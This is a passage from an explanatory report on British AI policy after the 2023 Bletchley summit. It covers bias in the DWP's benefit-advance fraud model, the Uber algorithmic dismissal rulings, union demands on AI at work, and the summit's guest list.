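The result for non-UK nationals is harder to judge. The model flagged them more than twice as often as UK nationals, and staff confirmed the flags about equally often in both groups. The model arguably treated the two groups alike, since a flag was equally good evidence of fraud in both, but an honest non-UK applicant was still more than twice as likely as an honest British one to face a check. Equally reliable flags and equal chances of a check for honest applicants are both reasonable standards of fairness, but where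 fraud is more common in one group, a model can meet both only by catching a smaller share of that group's fraud. These comparisons also assume that staff refused the right people. If staff were more ready to disbelieve foreigners, the model would appear more accurate for non-UK nationals than it was.

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", though it admitted that the model was not working as well as it should for some age groups and promised to retrain it. Campaigners drew a harsher conclusion from earlier data. An internal analysis from February 2024, covered in Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* lists disabled people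 among those the system discriminated against. The later figures do not support this for people who reported an illness, whom the model flagged much less often than others, although reporting an illness is not the same as having a disability in law.

The department has tested for discrimination by age, but not by any of the other eight characteristics that equality law protects. Too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questionnaire about these, so the published results do not show whether the model is unfair to women or to black claimants. Amnesty International told MPs, in evidence that Trendall quotes, that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

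The model has saved little money. The department's most senior official told MPs that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by picking out about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. It replies that the model is about three times better at finding fraud than random checks, but such a model could still find very little. Fraud on advances has fallen a good deal since 2020, but the same official attributed most of the fall to other controls. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the savings raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate.

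### What a wrongly flagged claimant can do

For most people whose advance the department eventually approves, a flag means a short delay, with a median of one day. They may also have to find and send extra evidence, according to NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, and someone who needs an advance to pay the rent may not be able to wait even a day. A claimant whom staff wrongly refuse may have to wait weeks for the first regular payment. That person can ask for an advance again, and the refusal does not automatically end the underlying claim. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official transparency record for the tool, also states that payment decisions "can be appealed as standard".

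A claimant has little chance of learning that a model was involved. The employee who handles the request is not told either, as a precaution against prejudging it. This precaution makes any bias in the model harder to challenge.

Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes several legal routes for challenging a decision. A claimant may object that it was made solely by automated means, but the department says a human always decides. A claimant may also allege discrimination or argue that the decision rested on something irrational. A discrimination case would probably need statistics about other claimants, which no individual can compile and which the department doesn't have for most protected characteristics. In practice, auditors, MPs and charities with lawyers have taken the lead.

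IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports an inquiry by the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of European citizens who settled in Britain before Brexit took full effect. Its staff visited the department, saw classified information and were satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model", though outsiders cannot examine the evidence. They took no further action. Their finding counters the accusation that the department programmed the model to flag foreigners as suspicious, but the disparity in the table could arise without such programming, as in the example of the bank accounts.

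Parliament has learned less. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and with what results for each protected group. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), included no figures by group and said that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The accuracy of that statement depends largely on what "directly" means, because the advances model refers requests to staff when it rates them as likely frauds.

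Four weeks later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, and that staff still made every decision. This model could affect far more money than the advances model does. The NAO counted 1.15 million claims reviewed under the review programme by March 2025, and the department expects the programme to save £13.6 billion by 2030.

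### Policing, surveillance and harms to women

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where offences will happen or who will commit them. Critics object that the records partly reflect where officers have looked for crime. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will record more crime there, and the software will send them back. In March 2022 a House of Lords inquiry concluded that police were adopting algorithms without properly examining whether they worked, and were "making it up as they go along", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*.

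Live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, raises the same worry about untested bias and the objection that it subjects everyone in a street to a search. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The technology continued to spread. In late 2024 a police procurement body under the Home Office sought bids for £20 million of facial recognition software, according to Tech Monitor. Both the ruling and the Lords inquiry came before Sunak was prime minister, so the summit could not have held back a response to them in those years.

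Deepfake abuse, in which someone makes fake sexual images of a real person, usually a woman, is an awkward example for the critics. Six days before the summit opened, the Online Safety Act became law and made it an offence in England and Wales to share such images without consent. The bill was already years old and was not a result of the summit. Still, the government's interest in extreme risks had not stopped it from legislating on a present harm it cared about.

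### The transparency standard and the disbanded board

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to explain what an algorithm does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, published it in November 2021. It would have been an obvious way to tell benefit claimants about the advances model. But it was voluntary, the March 2023 white paper did not mention it, and public bodies had filed six reports by November 2023.

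The government closed the centre's independent advisory board on 9 September of the same year without a public announcement, days after the Frontier AI Taskforce had announced its own board. The centre's eight advisers had learned of the decision around August. The timing supported the critics' argument, because the old board had worked on everyday uses of data and the new one was set up to advise on frontier risks.

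The technology department replied that the members had served fixed terms and that it was now "tapping into a broader group of expertise". A former member told Computer Weekly that the board could have continued. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and the board's interim chair, said that nobody had discussed the decision with him and that he had "strong suspicions" about it, but he did not say publicly what they were. The centre itself stayed open, and its staff continued to work on fairness and transparency.

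Extreme risk is a poor explanation for most of this. By the time anyone in Downing Street spoke publicly about extinction, the transparency standard had been languishing for over a year and the white paper that left it out had already been published. Only the closure of the board came later. A former senior official at the centre told The Record that interest had faded as the centre passed through four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. "They weren't invested in what we were doing," the official said, adding that the Office for AI had also struggled to get ministers' attention. People at the centre had expected it to become independent of government, perhaps with statutory powers, but ministers absorbed it into the technology department early in 2023.

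The former board member gave Computer Weekly a different account of how the two were connected. "It's easy to focus on future 'existential' risks," this person said, because doing so avoids examining what is happening now and acting on it. Looking into current uses means studying how software affects officials' judgement and what policies it serves, which "can raise tricky issues". On this account, ministers were already reluctant to deal with present harms, and extinction was a more comfortable subject. That fits the dates better, but the former member gave no evidence for this claim about ministers' motives.

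### Clark's questions

At the hearing on 8 November 2023, members of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pressed Matt Clifford and Emran Mian on these criticisms. Greg Clark, the chair, asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias by an AI system was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford replied. He denied reports that the summit had excluded the subject. He said each roundtable had opened with a presentation from the new AI Safety Institute, and one of these covered bias and social harms, including a demonstration of a model's bias against working-class users. Clifford called the question of whether this was a safety issue "semantics", but he thought most people in the room wanted the next generation of models to deal with it.

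The demonstration is evidence that officials had not forgotten bias, but the institute tested the general-purpose models behind chatbots, while the advances model does one narrow job with benefit claim data. A body set up to examine frontier AI would have had no reason to look at it, however seriously it took discrimination. The department that ran the model and existing regulators were responsible for systems like that.

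Clark therefore turned to the regulators. He compared Britain with the United States, where President Biden had signed an executive order on AI the week before. An accompanying draft memorandum would have required every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. It also set out detailed duties for uses such as predicting offenders, deciding immigration status and screening tenants. Britain, by contrast, had a voluntary standard and six reports. Donelan had said that Britain could move faster than the Americans, but Clark put it to Mian that "we are already behind".

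Mian answered, "On safety, we are moving very quickly." When Clark asked whether bias in tenant screening was also a safety issue, Mian agreed that safety included "issues that are presenting now". A few minutes earlier, however, he had used "non-safety issues" to mean the harms that arise when organisations use AI, and had left those to existing regulators. The broad definition made the government's programme sound comprehensive, but its new money and staff were going to work on safety in the narrower sense.

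Clark then asked where the British equivalent of the American directions was. Mian was not certain that Britain needed any. He cited the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law and had already explained how it applied to AI and taken enforcement action. He said the department's assessment was that the commissioner needed no further powers. When Clark asked to see the assessment, Mian offered to "take that away" and look at it. When pressed further, he said the government would cover the point in its response on the white paper or in a letter.

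His confidence in the commissioner's powers may have been justified. Judging by the advances model, powers do not seem to have been the main difficulty. Drawing on released documents, the left-wing outlet Novara Media reported in *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* that the department was already checking the model for bias by July 2023. The public learned about the results through freedom of information requests and pressure from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and the department did not publish detailed figures until July 2025.

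Clark's comparison slightly overstated American progress, since the memorandum was only a draft. It became weaker still when President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A new president can quickly undo rules that rest on an executive order, which is a reason to put them into law, as Clark's committee had wanted Britain to do.

### Transparency and the law since 2023

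Sunak's government made the transparency standard compulsory for Whitehall departments in February 2024, three months after Clark's questions. By late 2024, none had registered a tool since the requirement began. The public register listed nine tools, while outside records suggested that public bodies were using at least 55. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected that July, admitted that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent".

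The number then climbed quickly, and by April 2026 the register held 125 records, 12 of them from the DWP. The department's record for the advances model appeared in December 2025, about four years after the model came into use. The department withheld 17 pieces of information from the record, including how much data the tool uses and how that data is collected, saying that fraudsters might benefit. The requirement to publish comes from government guidance, not law. Selman pointed out that people can complain to a regulator if they are refused a document under freedom of information law, but not if a department leaves a field blank on its transparency record.

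The growth of the register counts against the idea that work on extreme risks had been holding it back. The safety institute was still operating when departments began to file their records. The difference was that ministers had issued an instruction, which they could have done in 2023, and campaigners and journalists had shown that departments were ignoring it.

Rules on automated decisions have moved the other way, at least in part. Data protection law used to bar organisations from making significant decisions about people solely by automated means, except in a few circumstances. Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows such decisions much more widely, while keeping tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. People have a right to be told about the decision, contest it and have a human review it. Sunak's government had been trying to loosen the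 same rule since early 2023, in a bill that reached Parliament before the extinction statement. Neither the bill nor the Act would do much for the flagged benefit claimant, because the protections apply only when no human is meaningfully involved in the decision.

### The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

The government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a programme that included evaluating AI's societal impacts, among them biased outputs and discrimination. The summit demonstration was an early example of this work. In February 2025 Kyle renamed the body the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes.

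Fifteen months after Clifford cited the institute's work on bias to MPs, the government removed bias from the institute's focus. Anyone who had accepted his assurance had reason to feel let down. To critics who had suspected in 2023 that "safety" would come to mean national security, the change looked like confirmation.

But a different government made that decision, under its own pressures. Three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and the new administration in Washington was hostile to anything that resembled controlling what AI systems say. The reference to freedom of speech fits that dispute better than it fits British complaints about benefits or policing. A reasonable guess is that ministers had an American audience in mind, but it is only a guess. The transparency register grew under the same ministers, so they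 had not given up on biased algorithms altogether, but had decided that this institute was the wrong place to deal with them.

Sunak's government bears some responsibility for how easy the change was. It had created the institute inside a government department, without an act of Parliament to define its purpose, and its own representative had left open whether the institute should cover bias at all. This meant a later minister could drop the subject simply by issuing a press release.

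## Work and jobs: what unions said was neglected

AI can harm workers when employers use it to manage them, for example by choosing whom to hire or dismiss, or to replace them. Critics in 2023 often raised both concerns together. Andrew Pakes, deputy general secretary of the union Prospect, did so in response to a speech Sunak gave six days before the summit. He said AI "threatens jobs" and could also worsen prejudice in recruitment and disciplinary processes, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*.

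These complaints call for different remedies. Workers unfairly dismissed by software need to know why and have a way to appeal, but an explanation does little for workers whose jobs have disappeared, who need new ones. The evidence also differed. In 2023 employers were already managing people with software, whereas the loss of jobs to AI was mostly a forecast, like the fears about frontier AI that unions thought were getting too much attention.

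### Four drivers against Uber

In an open letter to Sunak on the eve of the summit, unions and campaigners warned of "being fired from your job by algorithm", the TUC reported. A group of Uber drivers had recently shown a court what such a dismissal can involve.

Between 2018 and 2020 Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers, most of them in Britain, for what it called fraudulent activity. A driver without an account cannot take bookings through the app, so deactivation amounts to dismissal. In its messages to three of the drivers, Uber did not explain what they were supposed to have done, and it told all four that its decision was final. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has a subsidiary, with the support of their union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange.

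BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, gives Uber's account of the process. Software applied dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud. Two members of Uber's risk team then reviewed the case, and its protocols required them to consider other facts besides the software's output before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. This review mattered because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions with serious effects on people if software alone makes them. Uber said its staff had made these decisions. The drivers replied that the review was not meaningful and that nobody had let them give their side. They also wanted Uber to explain the logic of the system that had flagged them.

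On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found for three of the drivers. Uber had not shown how its staff had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers before deactivating them. The court held that the human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by Fountain Court Chambers). The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview first, which persuaded the court that a human had really been involved.

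The court ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors went into the decisions and how much weight each had. It rejected the company's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), considers the ruling only a partial victory for the right to an explanation, because the court limited that right to fully automated decisions. A worker has no such right if a manager properly considers the case and then follows the software's advice, even if that advice determined the outcome.

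On 5 October 2023, less than four weeks before the summit, a lower court in Amsterdam found that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal court's order in two of the drivers' cases. The company had supplied more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, and nothing useful about the automated part. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an announcement by the drivers' union, the judge thought that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, also gives the penalty as €584,000 and adds that €4,000 would accrue for each further day of non-compliance.

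Uber said it was disappointed and that its processes did include meaningful human review, as an earlier court had accepted. It also pointed out that the ruling concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances. This caution is reasonable, since four cases cannot show how often software dismisses people unfairly. But TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* describes two linked cases, brought by nine drivers, about more routine management. The court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to set pay and allocate work, and ordered a rival, Ola Cabs, to disclose how it used "fraud probability scores".

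Like the benefits model, Uber's fraud software was not a frontier model and was outside the summit's scope. The unions were complaining about something close to this.

### What unions asked for

Algorithmic management, the use of software to do a manager's work, had concerned unions for years before Sunak took up extinction risk. At a TUC conference two weeks after the Amsterdam ruling, Pakes said that AI could now "hire us, manage us, monitor us, promote us and fire us". He was more concerned about employers than the software, because they gained power over staff by knowing more about them. He said that monitoring had spread from warehouses to offices and people's homes during the pandemic, and that employers could sell the data they collected. Computer Weekly's *TUC says government is failing to protect workers from AI harms* (2023) also reports that the TUC wanted employers to have to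 reveal how they used AI to make decisions about staff, and workers to be able to have a human review those decisions. Kate Bell of the TUC called the March white paper's commitments "vague and flimsy".

Polls supported the unions, although the polls are better evidence of what workers disliked than of how many had been harmed by it. BritainThinks surveyed 2,209 workers in England and Wales for the TUC in a study published in 2022. According to the TUC, 60 per cent said they had experienced surveillance at work in the previous year. This included checks on browser histories and phone calls, which need not involve AI, so the figure is weak evidence of how many workers were managed by software.

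In May 2023 the pollster Opinium asked workers about generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. Prospect's *Public call for government regulation of generative AI at work* (2023) reports that 58% wanted the government to set rules on its use at work to protect jobs, while 12% thought the government should not interfere. In the same poll, 62% said they would be uncomfortable with algorithms deciding whom to hire and promote, and 45% did not expect their employer to involve them in decisions about new technology. In April 2024 YouGov surveyed 1,451 working adults online for the TUC, weighting the results to match the population. Of those surveyed, 71% opposed using AI in decisions about performance and bonuses, 77% opposed it for hiring and 86% for firing.

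Another group of workers, data labellers, prepares the material from which AI models learn, for example by tagging images or rating a chatbot's answers. At a Royal Society event a week before the summit, speakers from Human Rights Watch and the Tech Global Institute, a policy organisation, warned about the "complex supply chain" behind AI and said companies must respect the labour and human rights of the people in it. Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI agreed. Frontier models depend on labellers' work, so the government could not reasonably say that their treatment lay outside a meeting about frontier AI, as it could for a ride-hailing firm's fraud checks.

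### Sunak's "co-pilot"

The government's discussion paper on frontier AI, published the day before Sunak's October speech, did list labour market disruption among the risks. Work was not on the summit's formal agenda, however, and when the summit ended a reporter asked Sunak whether it should have dealt with nearer risks such as job losses. DatacenterDynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak* reports that he said people should see AI "much more as a copilot" than as something that would necessarily replace them. He gave the example of welfare caseworkers who already used AI to help them, LBC reported.

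According to the BBC's *AI summit*, Sunak accepted that AI would change the labour market and that nobody could predict exactly how. He said the government's job was to provide "a world-class education system", and mentioned a planned new qualification for school leavers, better technical training and more adult education.

That evening Sunak interviewed Elon Musk in front of an audience of business leaders. Sunak raised the subject of jobs himself and called the idea of AI taking them "still a concern", The Independent reported. Musk predicted that AI would become smarter than the smartest human and that "there will come a point where no job is needed", though people could still work for personal satisfaction. Sunak replied that he believed work gave people meaning and purpose. *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* (Henshall, 2023) describes Sunak's discomfort.

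In both conversations, Sunak was talking about AI replacing workers. Education may help a school leaver find work in a changed economy, but it doesn't help a driver find out why an algorithm ended his contract. The unions had asked for rights at work, and he offered none. He accepted the need for outside checks on companies that build powerful models, saying at the press conference that they could not be left to "mark their own homework" on safety, but he did not apply that principle to employers who use much simpler software to judge their staff.

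The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, replied the next day with *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023), which disputed the metaphor. It argued that employers tend to give helpful, co-pilot-like tools to people who already have higher wages and more control over their work. For others, the software sets the pace. A representative of the postal workers' union had told the institute's conference that week that AI had brought demands for more deliveries in each shift without more pay. A voice artist complained of replacement instead, saying that AI models trained on recordings from casting sessions had decimated their work, and that nobody had asked for consent or offered proper compensation.

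The institute said its own research had found net benefits for both the number and the quality of jobs when firms involved their workers in introducing AI, and it was not predicting mass unemployment. It wanted employers to be required to assess the effects on staff before adopting a new system, as a cross-party group of MPs had also recommended.

### A draft law and its reception

The TUC was already working on its own AI bill by the time of the summit. Its advisers first met on 21 September 2023. According to the TUC, they included the technology trade body techUK, the professional body for human resources and MPs from several parties. The barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters drafted the resulting *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, which the TUC published in April 2024.

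The bill covers "high-risk" decisions, meaning those that could affect a person's legal rights or have a similarly significant effect. Before using AI in such decisions, an employer would have to assess the risks to staff and consult them, and repeat the assessment at least once a year. Employees, workers and job applicants could demand a personal explanation of a decision that harmed them and have a human reconsider it. If someone alleged discrimination, the employer would have to prove that the system was not biased, though an employer that had bought the system and audited it thoroughly would have a defence. The risk assessment would also have to describe how the training data was collected and put together. This might prompt employers to ask about data labellers, but it would not raise the labellers' pay.

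The bill applies to decisions "taken or supported by" AI, so an employer could not escape it by having someone approve the software's recommendation. This would close the gap that Metikoš found in the Amsterdam ruling. Uber drivers would be entitled to reasons and a human review, but they could not claim unfair dismissal. The bill's protection against unfair dismissal by AI is only for employees, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided that Uber drivers were "workers", a category with fewer rights.

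Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like* points out that the bill had no government backing. Sunak's ministers had recently confirmed that they planned no AI legislation. Labour came to power in July 2024 with commitments to act on workplace surveillance and discriminatory algorithms. It passed a large Employment Rights Act on 18 December 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *What's in the Employment Rights Bill*, but Littler's *UK government consults workplace monitoring technologies* describes a 2026 consultation as the first significant step towards meeting those commitments.

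That consultation ran from 8 July to 30 September. Employment Law Worldview's *UK government issues consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026) explains that it asked whether Britain needs more regulation of surveillance tools, algorithmic management and AI-enabled decisions at work. The government could require employers to consult their staff, but Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* notes that ministers will first decide whether any intervention is justified.

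For now, British workers have to rely on more general laws. Employers must not discriminate, whether or not they use software, and health and safety law applies to workplaces run by algorithms. Since the Uber case, Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has loosened Britain's version of the rule that the drivers used to challenge dismissal by software alone. A British driver relying on domestic law today could therefore find it harder to argue that the automated decision was unlawful.

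Some disputes about British workers are still going through Dutch courts. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summary of a collective claim against Uber, alleges that the company unlawfully lets software set drivers' pay and allocate their trips. Consultants hired for the claim used data on actual trips to estimate that two-thirds of the British drivers in their sample had lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. The estimate is preliminary and comes from one side of a lawsuit. If it is roughly right, automated pay is a bigger problem for drivers than automated dismissal, because it affects every trip.

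Labour's slowness is hard to blame on talk of extinction. Littler links the hands-off approach to the government's ambition for Britain to be an "AI maker", which is about growth. Sunak made a similar argument in his October speech, saying he would not rush to regulate because innovation was a hallmark of the British economy.

### Jobs in 2026

Some on the right also feared that AI would replace workers. In her ConservativeHome article attacking the summit, Kuszynski cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could put 300 million full-time jobs at risk. But she didn't expect permanent mass unemployment. She wrote that cars had destroyed the carriage trade, but that the growth of the motor industry eventually created even more demand for labour. She wanted the summit to discuss the disruption along the way.

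Three years later, British employment figures show no sign of a collapse. Unemployment fell to 4.7% in the three months to August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Unemployment Falls but Long-Term Joblessness Rises* (2026), although vacancies declined and long-term unemployment rose. The national unemployment rate is a crude measure of AI's effect on jobs. If firms kept their existing staff but used AI instead of hiring juniors, vacancies would fall well before unemployment rose much. The 2026 figures fit this pattern, but an ordinary slowdown in hiring would look much the same.

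The evidence has strengthened the complaint about algorithmic management more than the complaint about AI replacing workers. Judges have examined specific dismissals and found some unlawful, and the British government now accepts that the issue deserves at least a consultation. There is no comparable evidence that AI has reduced the total number of jobs in Britain. This could change quickly, because the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023 and employers take time to reorganise around a new technology.

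In November 2026 the Labour MP Catherine Fookes asked what the government was doing to monitor AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs, which might be expected to be replaced first. The reply from the minister, Andrew Western, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), gave no figures for either. He said the government was monitoring both jobs created and jobs lost, and that the Budget had provided another £23 million for an AI Economics Institute to study the effects on employment and living standards. He also offered workers free AI training, with a target of equipping ten million people by 2030.

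## Who was invited to the summit and who was not

No trade union attended the summit. On 30 October 2023, two days before it opened, unions and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that he had left out the people with most at stake.

### The open letter

The TUC, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group organised the letter. Cantwell-Corn's press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, reproduces most of it. The signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that the government's involvement of civil society was "selective and limited". They called it a "closed door event" about frontier systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their examples of harm ranged from biometric surveillance to artists and small businesses losing out to a handful of technology giants.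 They wanted the communities most exposed to these harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley and in the work that followed.

Ministers could hardly have changed the guest list in two days, but they had heard the complaint before. When Matt Clifford announced the summit's size in early October, Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, told Tech Monitor that the summit risked becoming a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry".

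More than 100 organisations and individuals signed the letter, including Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Consumers International and the Open Data Institute. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* names seven British unions, among them Unite, Unison and the National Union of Journalists, and Worker Info Exchange, which had supported the Uber drivers in Amsterdam. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* also lists members of the House of Lords among the signatories.

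The largest signatories were union federations. The American AFL-CIO represents 12.5 million workers, the European Trade Union Confederation 45 million and the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) 191 million. These totals overlap, since the TUC belongs to both the European and the international bodies. A federation's leaders can also sign a letter that few of its members have read, so the letter is good evidence that organised labour objected but much weaker evidence of what individual members thought.

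Two of the people who signed the letter had advised the government on AI. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, a committee of outside experts, and Neil Lawrence had been interim chair of the data ethics board that ministers closed that September. Lawrence was already unhappy about the closure, but the two signatures still make it harder to dismiss the letter as a protest by people who did not know how government takes advice.

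### Counting the guests

The UK Government's list of confirmed attendees, last updated on 31 October, allows a partial check of who was invited. It names 120 governments and organisations besides the British hosts. Universities and civil society are under one heading, so separating them takes some judgement.

| Type of guest | Number |
|---|---|
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 |
| Governments other than Britain's | 27 |
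| Civil society groups, think tanks and funders | 18 |
| Universities and their institutes | 17 |
| Academies and other research bodies | 9 |
| International organisations | 7 |
| Other | 2 |
| Trade unions | 0 |

The research bodies include Mila, an AI institute in Quebec with close university ties, and two publicly funded British programmes. The "other" category contains the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an intergovernmental body, and Cohere for AI, a company's research lab. The industry total of 40 follows the government's grouping, which includes two non-profits, Apollo Research and EleutherAI, and the philanthropic Omidyar Group. Moving all three into civil society would make the totals 37 for industry and 21 for civil society. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 and found that half of the 40 had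 their headquarters in the United States.

None of these choices affects the figure for unions. The industry's employees had no collective representatives at Bletchley, although their employers were represented by the trade body techUK and the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had set up that summer.

It is less clear that there were too few civil society groups. Eight of the 18 worked mainly on present harms, rights or public involvement:

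- Ada Lovelace Institute
- AI Now Institute
- Algorithmic Justice League
- Center for Democracy and Technology
- Collective Intelligence Project
- Mozilla Foundation
- Partnership on AI
- Real ML

Seven of these ten organisations worked mainly on extreme risks or funded such work: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. The other three, Brookings, Carnegie and RAND, are general think tanks.

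The government invited some of its critics, including AI Now and Mozilla, which both signed the open letter and attended. But these groups mostly do research and advocacy. No organisation of benefit claimants, migrants or patients was on the list, so the charge that the summit marginalised affected communities is stronger than any claim that civil society was absent.

The list also counts organisations rather than people. The University of Oxford put attendance at about 150. A company's chief executive may have had more influence at the summit than a researcher from a charity.

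### Attendance without influence

Twelve of the civil society guests were also unhappy, and on the first day they issued a joint statement, Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), some signing for organisations and others as individuals. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing of AI systems at every stage and give regulators power to impose sanctions. They also said that the government had invited "only a small subset" of civil society groups, and that their views were "the perspectives of a limited few" who could not speak for all the communities that AI affects, particularly those outside the world's richer countries.

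Their influence over the agenda was small. By its own account, the UK Government published the summit's five objectives before inviting outside views. Only one of the four discussions of risk dealt with harm to society. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who signed the joint statement, reported back from that discussion and called for tests of AI models to include "societal metrics". Journalists could not attend the roundtables, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, so outsiders have to rely on such reports to judge who shaped the conversation.

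The most concrete result came from a smaller meeting. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the second day had a separate invitation list of nine developers. All nine agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for extreme risks before release. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* complains that organisers of these summits have consistently reserved the second day for closed talks between government and industry, with very few people from civil society. (Its own director, Amba Kak, spoke on the second day at Bletchley, so she was one of those few.)

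There are good reasons to negotiate access to commercially sensitive models in private. But a testing agreement also involves choosing which dangers to test for, and the civil society guests had views on that choice.

### Knowledge and the right to a say

In *Let's give people power over AI*, Jeni Tennison and Tim Davies of Connected by Data give two reasons for including people who are not AI specialists. The first is that people who have lived with automated decisions are "the real experts on AI's impact". The second is that the people a technology affects, rather than those who sell it, should have the moral authority to decide how it is used. Unlike the first reason, the second does not depend on these people knowing anything that the experts do not.

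The argument from knowledge works well for software already in use. Tennison and Davies cite the Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was not AI. It reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office disbelieved the branch managers who said so, and it prosecuted hundreds of them. The argument is weaker for much of the Bletchley agenda. Nobody has experienced an AI-aided biological attack, and a delivery driver is no better able than a minister to judge whether a model could help plan one.

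Still, the summit also discussed how frontier models would affect society, and unions would have known things about this that the labs did not. Some unions also represent technical workers. Prospect, which signed the letter, has members in the nuclear industry who know how safety rules work in practice. Mari Sako, a professor at Oxford's business school, noted the absence of professional associations, whose members both develop and use AI. She argued that safety depends partly on the informal norms these associations set.

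The argument from rights applies at least as strongly to catastrophic risks as to biased software, because a catastrophe could harm people who have never used AI. How much danger to accept in return for the benefits is also a question of values, which technical tests cannot settle. John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thought turning the Bletchley Declaration into regulation would require "serious democratic participation" rather than a process dominated by "technocratic elites".

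However, if everyone is affected, a union has no better claim to speak for the public than a consumer group, and elected ministers arguably have a better claim than either. This helps to justify a summit of governments, but it does less to justify one where unelected companies had 40 places and unions had none. Companies were there because they controlled the technology, which is a good reason to question them in front of the people exposed to the risk.

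However, Tennison and Davies's argument that people have a right to a say supports a lasting public role in decisions about AI more clearly than it supports a place at the two-day international summit at Bletchley. Much of their emphasis is on local decisions. For example, a neighbourhood might accept software that sends patrols to streets with many burglaries but reject software that increases the use of stop and search. They warn that global rule-making tends to leave people out or consult them superficially.

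### The official replies

In early October, Clifford wrote on X that the summit would have about 100 attendees, split roughly between ministers, chief executives of frontier companies, academics and representatives of international civil society. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), his reasons for the limit were the small venue and the aim of a tightly focused meeting.

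The published list does not fit this explanation very well. It had more guests than Clifford had forecast, and industry bodies outnumbered civil society bodies by more than two to one. He had said that the companies attending should be "those building the most powerful models", but they included Sony, Salesforce and the defence company Helsing. Some companies outside the frontier had an obvious reason to be there. Nvidia made the chips, for instance, and Trail of Bits tests software security. Salesforce had no such obvious reason, so the summit could also have made room for the TUC.

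The government admitted that places were limited but also pointed to the views it had sought in a consultation before the summit. Its partners in the consultation were two national academies (the Royal Society and the British Academy), the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, techUK and the Founders Forum. According to the official summary, hundreds of people took part in 24 events, most of them with a minister present. Critics shared many of the concerns recorded in the summary, such as discrimination, lost jobs in the creative industries and rules that favour technology giants over smaller firms. Some participants wanted the government to involve citizens.

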